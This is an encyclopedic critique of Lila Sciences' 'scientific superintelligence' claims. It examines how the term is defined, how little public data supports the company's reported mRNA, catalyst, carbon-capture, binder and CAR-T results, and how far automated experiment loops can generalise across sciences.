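# Skepticism and criticism of Lila Sciences' claims

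## What Lila claims, and the objection to the name "scientific superintelligence"

Lila Sciences is a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that develops AI models for science and builds automated laboratories for those models to run. Flagship Pioneering, the venture firm behind the vaccine maker Moderna, founded it in 2023 and kept it secret until March 2025. Lila says its goal is "scientific superintelligence", meaning AI that carries out every step of the scientific method better than humans can. Critics question that name, how much evidence the company has made public, whether its methods can work in fields as different as medicine and materials, and its valuation. Most of them write about AI in science generally and don't mention Lila, so their criticism applies only as far as Lila resembles the systems they had in mind.

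Flagship announced Lila and its $200 million in seed money in a press release, which is also on Lila's website (Lila Sciences, 2025). The company began as two Flagship projects, one on materials and one on biology, which merged because they faced similar problems and wanted to hire the same people. Its chief executive and co-founder, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, is a partner at Flagship whose earlier start-ups include Generate:Biomedicines and Indigo Ag, according to the Milken Institute's *Geoffrey von Maltzahn*. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, is chief scientist. Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer, was Generate's first head of machine learning, and Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli, a computational chemist, leads the work on materials and chemistry, according to StationLM's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*, a summary of a July 2026 podcast with the two men. Outside companies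 now use the laboratories too. Amazon launched a materials programme on 1 December 2026 that pairs its own researchers with Lila's AI and robots, Newsroom America reported.

### One turn of the loop

Lila calls its automated laboratories AI Science Factories. AI models direct the instruments and robots in them. Web Directions, in notes on the same podcast, describes robot arms, planar motors that move samples around, custom-built instruments and some machines that still run Windows 95.

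Each turn of the loop starts when a scientist types in what the system should look for, such as a catalyst that helps split water into hydrogen and oxygen and contains no scarce metal, and refines the request with the AI. The model forms a hypothesis about which materials might work and designs an experiment to test it. Robots and instruments make the candidates and measure them. The model then uses the measurements to revise its hypothesis and choose the next experiment. This process is a closed loop, and a laboratory that runs one with little human work is called a self-driving laboratory. In *The scientific sprint*, von Maltzahn told Sascha Brodsky of IBM that Lila's hydrogen project produced a new catalyst composition roughly every two weeks over four months.

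Beam puts the most emphasis on feeding experimental results back to the model. He told Tech Brew, in *Lila Sciences aims to build AI that thinks outside the box*, that a language model trained on the entire scientific literature could offer a set of possibly interesting hypotheses, most of them false. Only experiments can show which ones are true. By his account, the model in Lila's system interprets each result and then generates the next set of questions.

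### What "beyond human" at "every step" would require

Von Maltzahn told Brodsky that the company defines its goal as the ability "to conduct the scientific method at a level beyond human intelligence", and to do so "at every step of the process". Both phrases need more precise definitions before anyone could test the claim.

The phrase "every step" assumes a set list of steps, but Lila's own lists differ. Lila Sciences' homepage has four: generating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and learning from the results. At the launch, *Announcing Lila* (von Maltzahn, 2025) included two steps before the hypothesis, dreaming and modelling. The difference matters because a system could beat people at all four steps on the homepage while a person still decided what was worth studying. Even an agreed step can be hard to score. *Evaluating LLM hypothesis generation in biology is hard*,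 an essay about language models in general, argues that a wrong hypothesis may be a good one if it leads to an informative experiment, and that models produce ideas faster than anyone can test them.

"Beyond human" does not specify which humans. A graduate student, the best specialist in a field and a company with a hundred chemists are very different standards, and von Maltzahn does not choose among them. For the hydrogen project, Lila compared its speed with experts' estimate that conventional research would need a decade. In the launch release, it compared its genetic medicines and carbon-capture materials with products already on the market. In the Lifespan Research Institute's *George Church on Building "Scientific Superintelligence"*, Church says Lila exceeded industry milestones in almost every one of about twelve model systems. These comparisons all measure results or elapsed time,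 so a laboratory could win every one by running far more experiments than its rivals, without reasoning better than a good chemist at any step. A fair test would have to specify the step, the people and each side's budget.

The word also has an older and wider sense, made common by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligence far outperforms people in practically every field, including strategy and persuasion. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build this kind. Lila's version covers only science, so Newport's scepticism does not directly apply to it. Neither do forecasts that general superintelligence is near, which a reader might otherwise take as support for Lila.

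Lila has also loosened its wording. *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), published that September, describes scientific superintelligence as AI that "in many ways" significantly exceeds human intelligence across scientific domains, which is much easier to achieve than superiority at every step. Von Maltzahn had already mixed a strong claim with a weak one in his interview with Brodsky. He predicted that "something like 100% of science" would be handed over to AI within a decade, but then called the result "AI-assisted at every stage", a description many laboratories could meet without superintelligence.

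### A goal, or something already happening

Lila usually places superintelligence in the future. On its homepage, the company says it is "building" it, and *Announcing Lila's $350M Series A and Incredible Partners on Our Mission* (2025) lists "superhuman scientific performance" among the things the new funding would speed up. But the homepage also describes Lila's operating system as already executing "the entire scientific method autonomously". In the launch release, Flagship wrote of "fully autonomous labs" a few paragraphs before describing a platform that works "with human guidance".

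Autonomy and superiority are separate claims, since a machine can run a whole cycle unaided and still run it worse than a person would. *Scientific Superintelligence* (2026), a promotional piece that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis published in his newsletter Metatrends in April, conflates the two. Diamandis likens Lila's work to the chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, and to move 37 in the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a move that commentators had not thought possible from a machine. He quotes von Maltzahn's definition and writes of AI performing the scientific method "at superhuman speed and scale", adding: "This is not a prediction. It's already happening." His evidence is a handful of results that Lila reports. He also writes in one passage that the systems work "without human intervention" and later that Lila's laboratories need "minimal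 human intervention".

Diamandis tells his readers "I'm an investor" in Lila but doesn't say how much he invested. Lila's October 2025 funding announcement lists a group of investors from his Abundance360 membership programme among its new backers, also without an amount, and neither he nor Lila says whether his own stake is part of the group's. Von Maltzahn gave a talk titled "Building Scientific Superintelligence" at the programme's 2026 summit. On 26 April 2026, Lila posted the newsletter's opening paragraph on its own blog under the same headline, as *Scientific Superintelligence* (2026). The excerpt ends just before the words "This is not a prediction" and includes neither Diamandis's name nor his disclosure. ARK Invest, whose venture fund holds a share of Lila, has also spread the phrase. It hosted von Maltzahn on its podcast for over an hour in *How Lila Is Redefining Scientific Discovery*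 (2025).

The claim could still be true, but the newsletter cannot serve as an outside opinion that scientific superintelligence has arrived, because an investor wrote it. A reader who saw the text only on Lila's blog would have no way to know this.

One weakness of the analogy is that Deep Blue and AlphaGo each had a named human opponent, fixed rules and an undisputed result, all of which the definition of scientific superintelligence lacks. AlphaGo could also learn from millions of games because a finished game takes almost no effort to score. Marinka Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a preprint (a paper made public before peer review), makes the same distinction between mathematics, where a program can often check a candidate answer at once, and biology, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. She grants that AI systems have produced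 several findings that laboratories then confirmed, but she calls the full loop, from hypothesis through experiment to revised hypothesis, "still often anecdotal". Zitnik is writing about the whole field, so Lila could be an exception, but she wrote in August 2026, four months after Diamandis had declared the matter settled.

### McCray's objection

Patrick McCray, a historian of science, rejected the view of science that the name depends on. The New York Times had covered Lila's launch as a sign that AI would soon speed up the hypothesis-experiment-test cycle, a phrase SiliconANGLE (2025) also used. McCray replied that science does not work as such a cycle.

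The newspaper he was correcting had not misrepresented the company. Noubar Afeyan, Flagship's founder and Lila's chairman, said in the launch release that for all of human history the method "has been steadfast: we predict, test, learn, create". Von Maltzahn told Brodsky that the scientific process had been largely unchanged for centuries. These are historical claims, which a historian is entitled to dispute, and the definition of scientific superintelligence depends on them. If there is no single method with a settled list of steps, then "every step" has no fixed meaning, and whoever writes the list decides whether the machine meets the definition.

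The physicist Sara Imari Walker, in *The Death Of The Scientist*, makes a fuller version of the argument without mentioning Lila. She draws on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who rejected the idea of one universal scientific method, and adds that methods have tended to appear after the discoveries they supposedly produced. Scientists tidy their work into hypothesis and test when they write it up. Her best example is from before Newton, when astronomers who followed Ptolemy improved their predictions of the planets by adding more small circles to each orbit. Newton's theory won, she argues, because it explained more, covering both the fall of objects on Earth and the motion of the planets. A closed loop that scored itself only on predictive accuracy might have kept adding circles.

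This objection weakens the name "scientific superintelligence" more than it weakens the case for Lila's laboratories. Walker expects AI to play a large part in what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, the refinement of an accepted framework, and most of what Lila reports is work of that kind. Someone looking for a cheaper hydrogen catalyst knows beforehand what success is and how to measure it. Repeatedly proposing, making and measuring candidates is a sensible way to find one, regardless of how Copernicus or Einstein worked.

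The lack of a single method also doesn't show that machines cannot discover things. In *Science Needs Scientists*, Iulia Georgescu recalls a 1987 book, *Scientific Discovery*, that accepted that no unique process accounts for discovery but automated a good deal of it anyway by treating it as a set of problem-solving tasks. The book's programs rediscovered many known laws of physics and chemistry by searching trees of possibilities. They failed on larger problems because the number of branches exploded, a practical limit that faster machines and better models can push back. Georgescu's own reservation is that "to discover is not to understand." On the view she takes from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a theory becomes intelligible only when scientists have the skill to use it fruitfully. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, a *Nature* paper from before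 Lila's launch, similarly warns that science with more AI may "produce more but understand less".

Lila could avoid McCray's objection by dropping the method from its definition and pointing to discoveries instead. The argument would continue, though, because experts disagree about what counts as a discovery by an AI. That disagreement is the subject of RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025). *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, provides a more modest vocabulary by linking each stage of research to levels of AI autonomy. "Superintelligence" invites a single yes or no, but a company using such a scale can claim a high level at one stage and a low one at another.

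Almost no one else has criticised the label as Lila uses it. When the company launched, David Baker, the biochemist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, wished it well but said its aim seemed beyond anything he knew of in scientific discovery, and that he thought of AI more as a tool. His doubt is about whether the goal is reachable, while McCray's is about whether it is well defined. Brodsky's article, which mentions Lila, also quotes Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that AI will give us "a country of yes-men on servers", good at answering known questions and poor at challenging accepted ideas. But Wolf was responding to general predictions of a century's progress in a few years, not to Lila.

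### Lila's answers

When his interviewer observed that Lila was talking about superintelligence, Church replied, "Scientific, not general superintelligence." He makes this distinction partly for safety. He argues that an AI confined to science has no occasion to consider whether humans are worth keeping, a question he would rather not hand to a new kind of mind. The system he describes is also less unified than the name suggests. It has one language model that people talk to, separate models for each scientific enterprise, and a layer above them that gets better at producing the next specific model. In *Building Scientific Superintelligence to solve humankind's greatest challenges*, Lila says it wants a "single, general platform" in place of many narrow tools. That is compatible with Church's account, since a platform can contain many models, but Diamandis's "one unified intelligence" is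 harder to reconcile with it.

Church, the company's chief scientist, is cautious about the future of human scientists, and his caution counts against the definition. He expects science to remain a hybrid of people and machines, though he prefaces this with "I don't know". He also mentions considerable scepticism about how hard it is to get a machine to think outside the box, "or even think of what the box should be". He treats this as an open problem, yet deciding what the box should be comes first in any list of steps.

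Kenneth Stanley has the most direct reply to McCray, because he largely agrees with him. Stanley is a computer scientist who led a team at OpenAI before joining Lila. He studies open-endedness, which is search that has no fixed target and keeps finding new and interesting things, as biological evolution does. In 2007 he and his students built Picbreeder, a website that generated mutated offspring of whichever picture a visitor liked. Stanley once picked an image that looked like an alien face, and after several generations it had become a racing car, though nobody aiming for a car would have started from the face. He concluded that pursuing a goal directly can prevent you from reaching it, and he and others later developed "quality-diversity" algorithms. An ordinary optimiser searching for the best restaurant in San Francisco returns the one with the highest reviews, while a quality-diversity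 algorithm returns the best at each price in each neighbourhood.

Open-ended search meets part of the objection. Stanley told Tech Brew that solving a given problem is "somewhat orthogonal" to having an interesting idea when nobody has posed a problem yet, which is close to what Lila's critics say the cycle leaves out. The worry in the *Nature* paper that AI will narrow science to a few dominant methods and questions also applies less to a laboratory that pursues many different lines of work. But people did the choosing in Picbreeder, and a machine that worked alone would need its own sense of what is interesting. Judging the interestingness of ideas is one of four research areas that Stanley's team planned to cover in a white paper in the autumn of 2026. Open-ended search also does little to address Walker's point that a discovery becomes science only when other people argue over it and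 accept it.

Stanley's team acknowledges that the problem is unsolved. Stanley told Tech Brew in 2025 that creativity is "not something that happens reliably right now" in AI. In a job advertisement for the team, *Machine Learning Scientist, Open-Endedness*, Lila calls the creativity of current models "derivative". Thomas Sheppard, who connects the team with Lila's applied scientists, said in September 2026 that truly transformative creativity needs "probably another breakthrough". His colleague Joel Lehman is more hopeful because evolution, "a simple brainless algorithm", produced humans.

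According to the same article, people will still set priorities, allocate resources, check that results make sense and contribute creative ideas in Lila's automated science. These duties are reasonable but hard to reconcile with von Maltzahn's definition. Few working scientists would deny that they are steps of the scientific method, and if they are, Lila still expects to need people for parts of that method.

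## How much of the evidence for Lila's discoveries is public

An outsider checking one of Lila's discoveries would need to know exactly what Lila made, such as the composition of a catalyst or the sequence of an mRNA (the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making a protein). They would also need to know what Lila compared it with, how many samples or animals it tested, and the results for all of them, including the poor ones. Then another laboratory would have to make the same thing and get the same result. Peer review helps, but reviewers read the data and rarely repeat the experiments.

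In the launch release, Flagship listed four results: genetic medicines that outperform products on the market, hundreds of antibodies and other binders (molecules that attach to a chosen target), hydrogen catalysts free of platinum-group metals, and a new carbon-capture material. In *Lila Sciences*, a company profile for the investment adviser Contrary Research, Nangia (2025) found that Lila had released no data on any of them by December 2025, though he does not explain how he searched. Nangia still writes that Lila has "demonstrated the feasibility of its platform" through these results, which could reassure investors even though nobody outside the company could check them. Lila claimed far more results, "thousands of discoveries", when it announced a $235 million funding round.

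Some data have come out since. Lila Sciences' *From prompt to CAR-T* (2026), posted on 28 August, includes charts of the company's mRNA and CAR-T results. Von Maltzahn updated several other claims in a conference talk in May 2026, transcribed in Milken Institute's *Things That Will Blow Your Mind* (2026).

| Claim | Date and setting | Data given |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA that outperforms the Moderna and BioNTech vaccine sequences | April 2025, interview (threefold); April 2026, investor's newsletter (tenfold); August 2026, Lila's website | Summary results and a half-life chart; no sequences |
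| Hydrogen catalysts without platinum-group metals | March 2025, launch; April 2025, interview (1,000 times cheaper); May 2026, conference talk | No composition or test results |
| Carbon-capture materials | March 2025, launch | No composition or test results |
| Antibodies and other binders | March 2025, launch (hundreds); May 2026, conference talk (every cell-surface protein) | No sequences or binding strengths |
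| CAR-T therapy made inside the body | April 2026, investor's newsletter; August 2026, Lila's website | Chart of B-cell levels in monkeys; no dose or number of animals |

### Messenger RNA

Lila's threefold and tenfold mRNA claims, made about a year apart, measure different things. In April 2025, according to Nangia, von Maltzahn told an interviewer that three people with no expertise in mRNA had used the platform for four months and found sequences more than three times as efficient as those in the BioNTech and Moderna vaccines. Efficiency meant how much protein the mRNA produced. The tenfold figure measures how long production lasts. In his May 2026 talk, von Maltzahn said Lila's designs were doing at 15 days what the vaccine sequences do at a day and a half. Diamandis had printed the same two numbers in Metatrends a month earlier and called them "a 10x improvement", just after describing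 the mRNA as "twice as effective" as the leading companies' technology.

Lila's August post makes a slightly different comparison. Lila's mRNA produced as much erythropoietin, a protein that stimulates the production of red blood cells, on day 15 as a benchmark mRNA did on day 2. The ratio of days is 7.5, but how much longer Lila's mRNA lasted depends on where the two started. If both began at the same level and faded at steady rates, Lila's would have to last 7.5 times as long. But if the benchmark's output halved every day and Lila's began three times higher, as the 2025 claim might suggest, Lila's output would only need to halve about every four days to give the same result. An outsider would need both complete curves to tell these cases apart.

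Lila also measured how long its mRNAs survived in a line of human liver cells. It tested designs for six proteins and reports that, for each protein, they lasted substantially longer than published sequences. This is encouraging, because a result for one protein could be luck. Lila acknowledges that it compared its designs with the best published sequences because drug makers do not disclose their proprietary ones. Its mRNA may therefore outperform the mRNA in the 2020 vaccines but not what Moderna is developing now.

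Lila could run the test only because its competitors' sequences were available to copy. The post contains none of Lila's own sequences, though the company has tested more than 950,000.

### Catalysts, carbon capture and binders

The best catalysts for the oxygen-releasing half of water splitting contain iridium. Northwestern University's *Clean hydrogen's iridium problem solved in an afternoon* (2025), an article about another attempt to replace the metal, puts its price at nearly $5,000 an ounce. John Gregoire, then Lila's senior vice president of physical sciences, said at the launch that the company had found an iridium-free catalyst within a couple of months of starting its automated laboratory, according to Latitude Media's *This superintelligence platform just raised $200m in seed funding*. In April 2025, von Maltzahn said the electrodes used common metals, performed comparably to platinum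 and cost a thousandth as much.

The thousandfold saving is weak evidence of a discovery. Nickel costs well under a dollar an ounce, so almost any electrode made from common metals, even one that barely worked, would offer about the same saving. Mentat's *The catalyst claim that grew in transit*, published on an anonymous website, reports that the multiple had grown to 10,000 by the 2026 Abundance Summit, with no new experiment behind it. That figure needs a better source, since it does not appear in Diamandis's April newsletter. Comparing different metals could also account for the whole increase.

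Neither von Maltzahn's talk nor the July 2026 Latent Space podcast includes figures for the catalyst's overpotential (the extra energy the reaction wastes), current or lifetime, or specifies whether it is for acidic or alkaline electrolysers. Gómez-Bombarelli explained on the podcast that a catalyst's quality depends partly on its overpotential. An electrode also has to carry a useful current and survive for thousands of hours. The type of electrolyser matters because alkaline machines have used nickel electrodes for decades, while iridium is hard to replace in acidic ones, where common metals tend to dissolve. Lila presumably has the missing figures, since Gómez-Bombarelli said that it measures both catalysis and stability.

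The company's descriptions of its best catalyst also vary in strength. Von Maltzahn said in May that it was the highest-performing one without a precious metal "as far as we know", and that Lila's common-metal compositions can emulate what had required precious ones. In July, Beam described the family it came from as the best such catalysts "that we've made", which compares them only with Lila's own. This catalyst came from suggestions the AI made around December 2025, so it cannot be the one Lila announced at its launch. A specialist at Lila, who is also a co-founder, thought many of those suggestions made no sense, and the company offers his surprise as a sign of the AI's originality. It may be, but judging the catalyst's performance would require measurements of its current and lifetime.

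There is less public evidence for the carbon-capture claim. Lila said at launch that its materials had better capacity, thermal stability and binding kinetics than "leading products", but didn't name the products. Gómez-Bombarelli has since described how Lila tests such materials. The standard method is to seal a sample in a box with a known amount of gas and measure the pressure drop as the material absorbs it, which takes about a day per sample. Lila measures a related property instead and can test 96 samples in an hour. This is a sensible way to screen candidates, but anyone claiming to beat a commercial product should retest their best materials with the standard method, because others will use it to judge the claim. Gómez-Bombarelli did not say how closely the results of the two methods agree.

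Lila's binder claim grew from hundreds of molecules to a complete set. Von Maltzahn said in May that a small team, with about a thousand AI agents, had found binders for every protein on the surface of every cell in the body. He didn't say how many designs failed, how tightly the successful ones bind, or whether the laboratory confirmed every binder or the AI only predicted some. A hit rate would make the claim easier to assess. Nangia's profile gives one for a competitor, Chai Discovery, whose model finds working antibodies in 20% of attempts.

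### The CAR-T claim

CAR-T therapy gives a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, a new receptor that directs them to kill other cells, usually B cells, which turn malignant in some blood cancers and make harmful antibodies in some autoimmune diseases. Doctors normally remove the T cells, engineer them in a laboratory and put them back, which Beam says costs about $400,000 per infusion. In vivo CAR-T engineers the cells inside the body. An infusion delivers mRNA for the receptor in lipid nanoparticles, tiny balls of fat with a tag that targets T cells.

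In April 2026 Diamandis wrote that Lila had spent $3 million and six months on a therapy that outperformed one "recently acquired for $2.1 billion", and that its AI had explored 300,000 variants while the competitor tested 13. The competitor was Capstan Therapeutics, which AbbVie bought in 2025 for up to $2.1 billion. Mentat's *Thirteen designs versus a few hundred thousand* reports that the number of variants ranges from 200,000 to 300,000 depending on the account.

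Lila's August post describes the experiment. Von Maltzahn suggested the project over the Fourth of July weekend in 2025, and three scientists with no background in CAR-T took it on. Within two weeks they had designed mRNAs for a receptor that recognises CD20, a protein on B cells, packed them into nanoparticles that target a marker on killer T cells, and begun testing them in cell culture. They moved on to mice and then monkeys, which received the therapy intravenously.

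The B cells in the monkeys' blood fell to almost nothing by day 4. Lila writes that the depletion lasted through day 14, but its own chart shows the count had recovered to 45% of the starting level by then. With the competitor's version the count was at 146%, so Lila's still looks much better. The company leaves out the number of monkeys, the dose, any side effects and how much the animals varied, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the gap. Monkey studies are often small, and in a group of two or three, one unusual animal could account for a good part of the difference.

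Lila also leaves the competitor unnamed. Beam said on the podcast that depletion was significantly better than "what was shown" in Capstan's data, which sounds like a comparison with published results. But a note at the end of the post attributes the benchmark comparisons to Lila's own experiments. In that case Lila must have made its own copy of the competitor's mRNA, and it is unclear whether it copied the nanoparticle too. If both mRNAs were delivered in Lila's particle, the experiment compared only the mRNAs, which is a fair test of Lila's speciality but does not show that its therapy works better than Capstan's.

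Capstan's data, by contrast, are published in *Science*. *In vivo CAR T cell generation to treat cancer and autoimmune disease*, by Hunter and colleagues, reported tumour control in animals and B-cell depletion in both the blood and the tissues of monkeys. Lila reports only on blood. The depletion in the *Science* paper was deliberately deep but temporary, an "immune reset" for autoimmune disease. Which result is better depends on the disease, because longer depletion might be better against a cancer, but a patient with an autoimmune disease may want healthy B cells back soon.

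Capstan also had a therapy in human testing, as Mentat points out, while Lila's results are preclinical, meaning they come only from cells and animals. Beam said that Lila will not run a clinical trial of its own, and that 5% to 8% of drugs that enter trials are eventually approved. Diamandis said "the cheaper one won" even though Lila's work has not been through clinical trials, where most drugs fail.

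### Three million against two billion

The $2.1 billion was the most AbbVie might pay for Capstan. It reflected what AbbVie thought the company's drugs, patents and staff could earn, not what the therapy cost to develop. A start-up can spend far more or far less on developing a drug than the drug turns out to be worth.

On the same podcast, Beam gave a better figure for comparison, saying Capstan spent about $100 million on research and development over roughly six years. Lila's therapy was 700 times cheaper than Capstan's by Diamandis's numbers, but about 33 times cheaper using Beam's figure. In its own post, Lila estimates only a tenfold reduction from conventional costs.

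Tenfold would still be impressive, but it probably overstates Lila's achievement. By July 2025 the company already had long-lasting mRNA, and Beam said it had been working separately on binders and nanoparticles. Lila therefore had these parts when the six months began, and nobody has said how much of the earlier work, or of the laboratory, the $3 million covers. Lila also used the same general design as Capstan, an mRNA for a receptor inside a nanoparticle aimed at the same T cells. A team that follows a design already known to work avoids many of the dead ends that the first team paid for.

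The contrast between 300,000 variants and 13 has a similar problem. Lila's August post gives no count of CAR-T designs, but it does give a total for all the mRNAs the platform has tested, more than 950,000, about 17 times the number a year before. That implies around 56,000 in August 2025, so the total would have passed 300,000 some months later. The newsletter's 300,000 may be that running total, most of it unrelated to CAR-T. If so, it measures how much general knowledge of mRNA the AI had to draw on, which is relevant but not comparable with 13 finished candidates.

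Other companies have reached similar results, some of them quickly. Lila calls its monkey data "seemingly best-in-class". CREATE Medicines (2026) called its own data "industry-leading" that February, when it reported complete B-cell depletion. Acuitas (2026) presented a nanoparticle for the same T cells at the May gene-therapy meeting in Boston where Lila says it showed its work. Mirai Bio (2026), another Flagship company, also presented there. It went from an idea for a nanoparticle to B-cell depletion in monkeys in ten months, using an anti-CD20 receptor like Lila's. Lila and Mirai don't mention each other. If Mirai worked without Lila's platform, Lila's six months is fast but not ten times faster than a specialist. Mirai also lists abstract numbers and presenters that a reader can look up, and Lila's post lists neither.

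### Lila's publications and its reasons for secrecy

Lila researchers can publish a paper on software or training methods, or an essay on the future of chemistry, without providing evidence for any of these discoveries. One example is *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a September comment whose ten authors include two Lila researchers. It repeats the claim that Lila has found better hydrogen catalysts and mRNA therapies that outperform commercial candidates, but provides neither data nor a reference. It does cite a journal article for an academic laboratory's catalyst, which was found in 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60. Huerta and colleagues also argue that chemistry "cannot afford to build its future on black-box commercial services", a standard that Lila's own results do not yet meet.

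Lila has commercial reasons to keep its data private. Beam calls the company's ability to generate data its "moat", and Lila has used the CAR-T result to start several partnerships. Competitors can study and improve a published sequence. Publishing before filing a patent application can also prevent an inventor from getting a patent, but this justifies waiting only until the application is filed. Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, so any that Lila filed before its March 2025 launch should have become public by about September 2026. Those records could contain compositions or sequences that the announcements omit.

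Lila's youth is a fair excuse for the limited public evidence on its CAR-T work, which is about a year old, but a weaker one for the catalysts and carbon-capture materials it announced 21 months ago. Capstan, also a young company, published its monkey data, and AbbVie still bought it. Gregoire told Latitude Media at the launch that the intelligence the model gained from finding the catalyst might be worth more than the patent rights to it. If he is right, Lila would lose little by publishing the catalyst.

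Beam said that Lila has built about a thousand scientific test environments for AI models and will "almost surely" make some of them public, probably with some training data. Outsiders could then check von Maltzahn's claim that Lila's model gets the highest scores on the hardest benchmarks Lila has tried, though a good score would not show that a particular catalyst works.

In May 2025 Gómez-Bombarelli told *Chemical & Engineering News* that papers based only on data from models like ChatGPT "don't feel like science", according to MIT's *A guide to navigating AI chemistry hype* (2025). He was concerned about reproducibility, the lack of benchmarks and the need for real-world validation. Lila avoids his main complaint, because its robots make and measure real materials. On the podcast a year later he said that AI science must meet the same standard as science led by people. Beam added that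 Lila can rerun an experiment at the push of a button, which should catch many mistakes. But a rerun would repeat any error in the instruments or assumptions, because it uses the same ones.

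## Whether automated experiment loops can work across different sciences

Lila wants a single system to work on medicines, catalysts, coatings and superconductors. Such a system could be "general" in three different senses, and Lila could achieve one without the others.

General reasoning means one AI model can plan experiments and interpret results in many sciences. Lila could show this by testing its model against the best general-purpose models and the best specialist software on unpublished problems from each science. General handling means one set of robots and instruments can carry out many kinds of experiment. Lila could show this by listing the procedures its laboratory completes without a person, along with failure rates and the time needed to set up a new procedure. Transfer means learning in one science improves results in another. Lila could test this by training two models on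 the same catalyst data, adding biology data to only one, and counting how many experiments each needs to find a good catalyst.

Lila Sciences' *LILA's ADVANCED AI* uses the slogan "breadth is depth" and says that gains in reasoning, tool use and experimental design "transfer broadly" across fields.

### Rotman's visit and what has changed since

David Rotman of *MIT Technology Review* described a visit to Lila in December 2025. A machine was making thin films, layers of mixed elements that might work as catalysts, from recipes chosen by an AI agent. A person carried the finished samples to another part of the lab for testing. AI then suggested the next round of experiments, and a scientist had to approve each step. Rotman found the labs largely empty. A photograph in MIT DMSE's *AI-driven labs aim to accelerate materials discovery* (2025), the university's notice of his article, shows three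 Lila scientists examining film samples before transport. That same month Nangia reported that Lila had one AI Science Factory, still in development, with separate set-ups for life science, chemistry and materials.

By July 2026 Lila's staff were spending less time double-checking the AI's ideas. Gómez-Bombarelli said in the Latent Space interview that people had approved the AI's decisions until about three months earlier, when its odd suggestions began to turn out surprisingly well. Beam said that magnetic tracks connected almost every instrument Lila had bought, but that this was "not totally" true yet across biology and materials. Lila was also preparing a 100,000-square-foot site in Cambridge where mobile robots would carry some samples.

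People still do some of the physical work. They take samples to machines that are hard to connect, and they uncap test tubes, which is difficult for robots. Beam doesn't regard this as a failure, because Lila's priority is flexibility and the AI can send an instruction to a person as easily as to a robot arm. This is a reasonable way to run a laboratory and may be the cheapest way to collect varied data. But Lila can add a new science by adding people, so the number of fields it works in is weak evidence of how general its robots are.

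Beam also said that in reasoning tests on gene editing and protocols for making proteins, the model scored about 80% on its first attempt and humans scored zero. The human score suggests the test was unusual, since biologists routinely write such protocols. He said "no, not yet" when asked whether the AI was designing fully open-ended experiments.

### Powders, furnaces and missing instruments

Robots handle liquids easily, and most molecular biology involves moving small volumes of liquid between plastic plates with 96 wells. A pump can measure out a millionth of a litre of almost any watery solution, dissolved molecules mix largely by themselves, and a machine can often read the result by shining light through the plate.

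In solid-state synthesis, the usual way to make ceramics and many battery materials, chemists weigh powders, grind them together and heat them for hours, often to around 1,000°C. Powders clump, pick up static charge and flow unevenly, so a dispenser that works for one may jam on the next. Because atoms move slowly through solids, the grains may react only at their edges and leave a mixture. Someone then has to work out what it contains, usually from how it scatters X-rays.

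The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, operated by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, shows what automating experiments takes in practice. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the lab's robots handle powders around the clock and work through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem from bed using the lab's cameras. The team once had to rig up a fake finger to press a machine's start button.

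Lila avoids much of this trouble by making thin films. Its machine knocks atoms off solid sources in a vacuum chamber and lets them settle on a surface, which uses very little material and allows almost any mixture of elements. But a film may behave differently from the powder or electrode a factory would use. Gómez-Bombarelli is aware of this problem, and once prepared a lecture called "the bittersweet lesson" arguing that in chemistry and materials "only the things that you can scale matter". Lila's robots also make its hydrogen catalysts in a larger form, as an ink of nanoparticles spread over a spinning plate.

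A new hypothesis may also need a measurement that no instrument in the laboratory can make. Beam hopes that within two years adding an instrument will take 30 minutes instead of 30 days, but that assumes the instrument already exists. Lila had to build its own for its fast carbon-capture test. If an AI is allowed to propose only experiments that the existing machines can measure, it will tend to favour questions that can be answered with those machines and may never discover what it missed.

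Self-driving laboratories across the field are limited to particular domains. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines one as a laboratory that works "within a defined experimental domain". Ross King has built two such systems, and even within biology he used separate robots, Adam to study yeast genes and Eve to screen potential drugs. But he thinks engineers can now build far more general machines, and that the hard part is integrating existing components.

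*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that photograph a laboratory, build a simulated copy of it, work out which abilities an experiment needs and write the missing ones. The agents practise in the simulation, then refine delicate movements on the real robot. In the main demonstration, they made quantum dots, tiny crystals whose size determines the colour of light they emit. The system wrote and ran 236 commands for a liquid-handling robot, then moved the plate through 19 robotic stages to seal it and load it into an optical reader. A person supplied the initial information and approved the plan.

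This is progress on general handling, and it weakens the argument that every new experiment needs months of engineering. But the agents connected existing commercial instruments, rather than inventing one, to run a liquid experiment based on known chemistry. Powders would be a harder test. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review covering work up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) conclude that self-driving laboratories have shown "bounded feasibility rather than unattended open-world reliability".

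Easier set-up would help Lila's competitors too. According to Beam, Lila's engineers wrote their own control software for many machines. Zhu and Cai report that in August 2026 Anthropic previewed a standard that would let AI agents find and operate many kinds of programmable device. If manufacturers adopt something like it, much of Lila's software work will be easier to copy.

### The DeepMind and A-Lab disputes

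A November 2023 announcement helps explain why materials scientists distrust large counts of AI discoveries. Google DeepMind published a list of 2.2 million predicted crystals and judged about 380,000 of them stable enough to try making. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that other laboratories had independently made more than 700 of the predicted structures. Those results support the stability predictions but don't show that the materials are useful.

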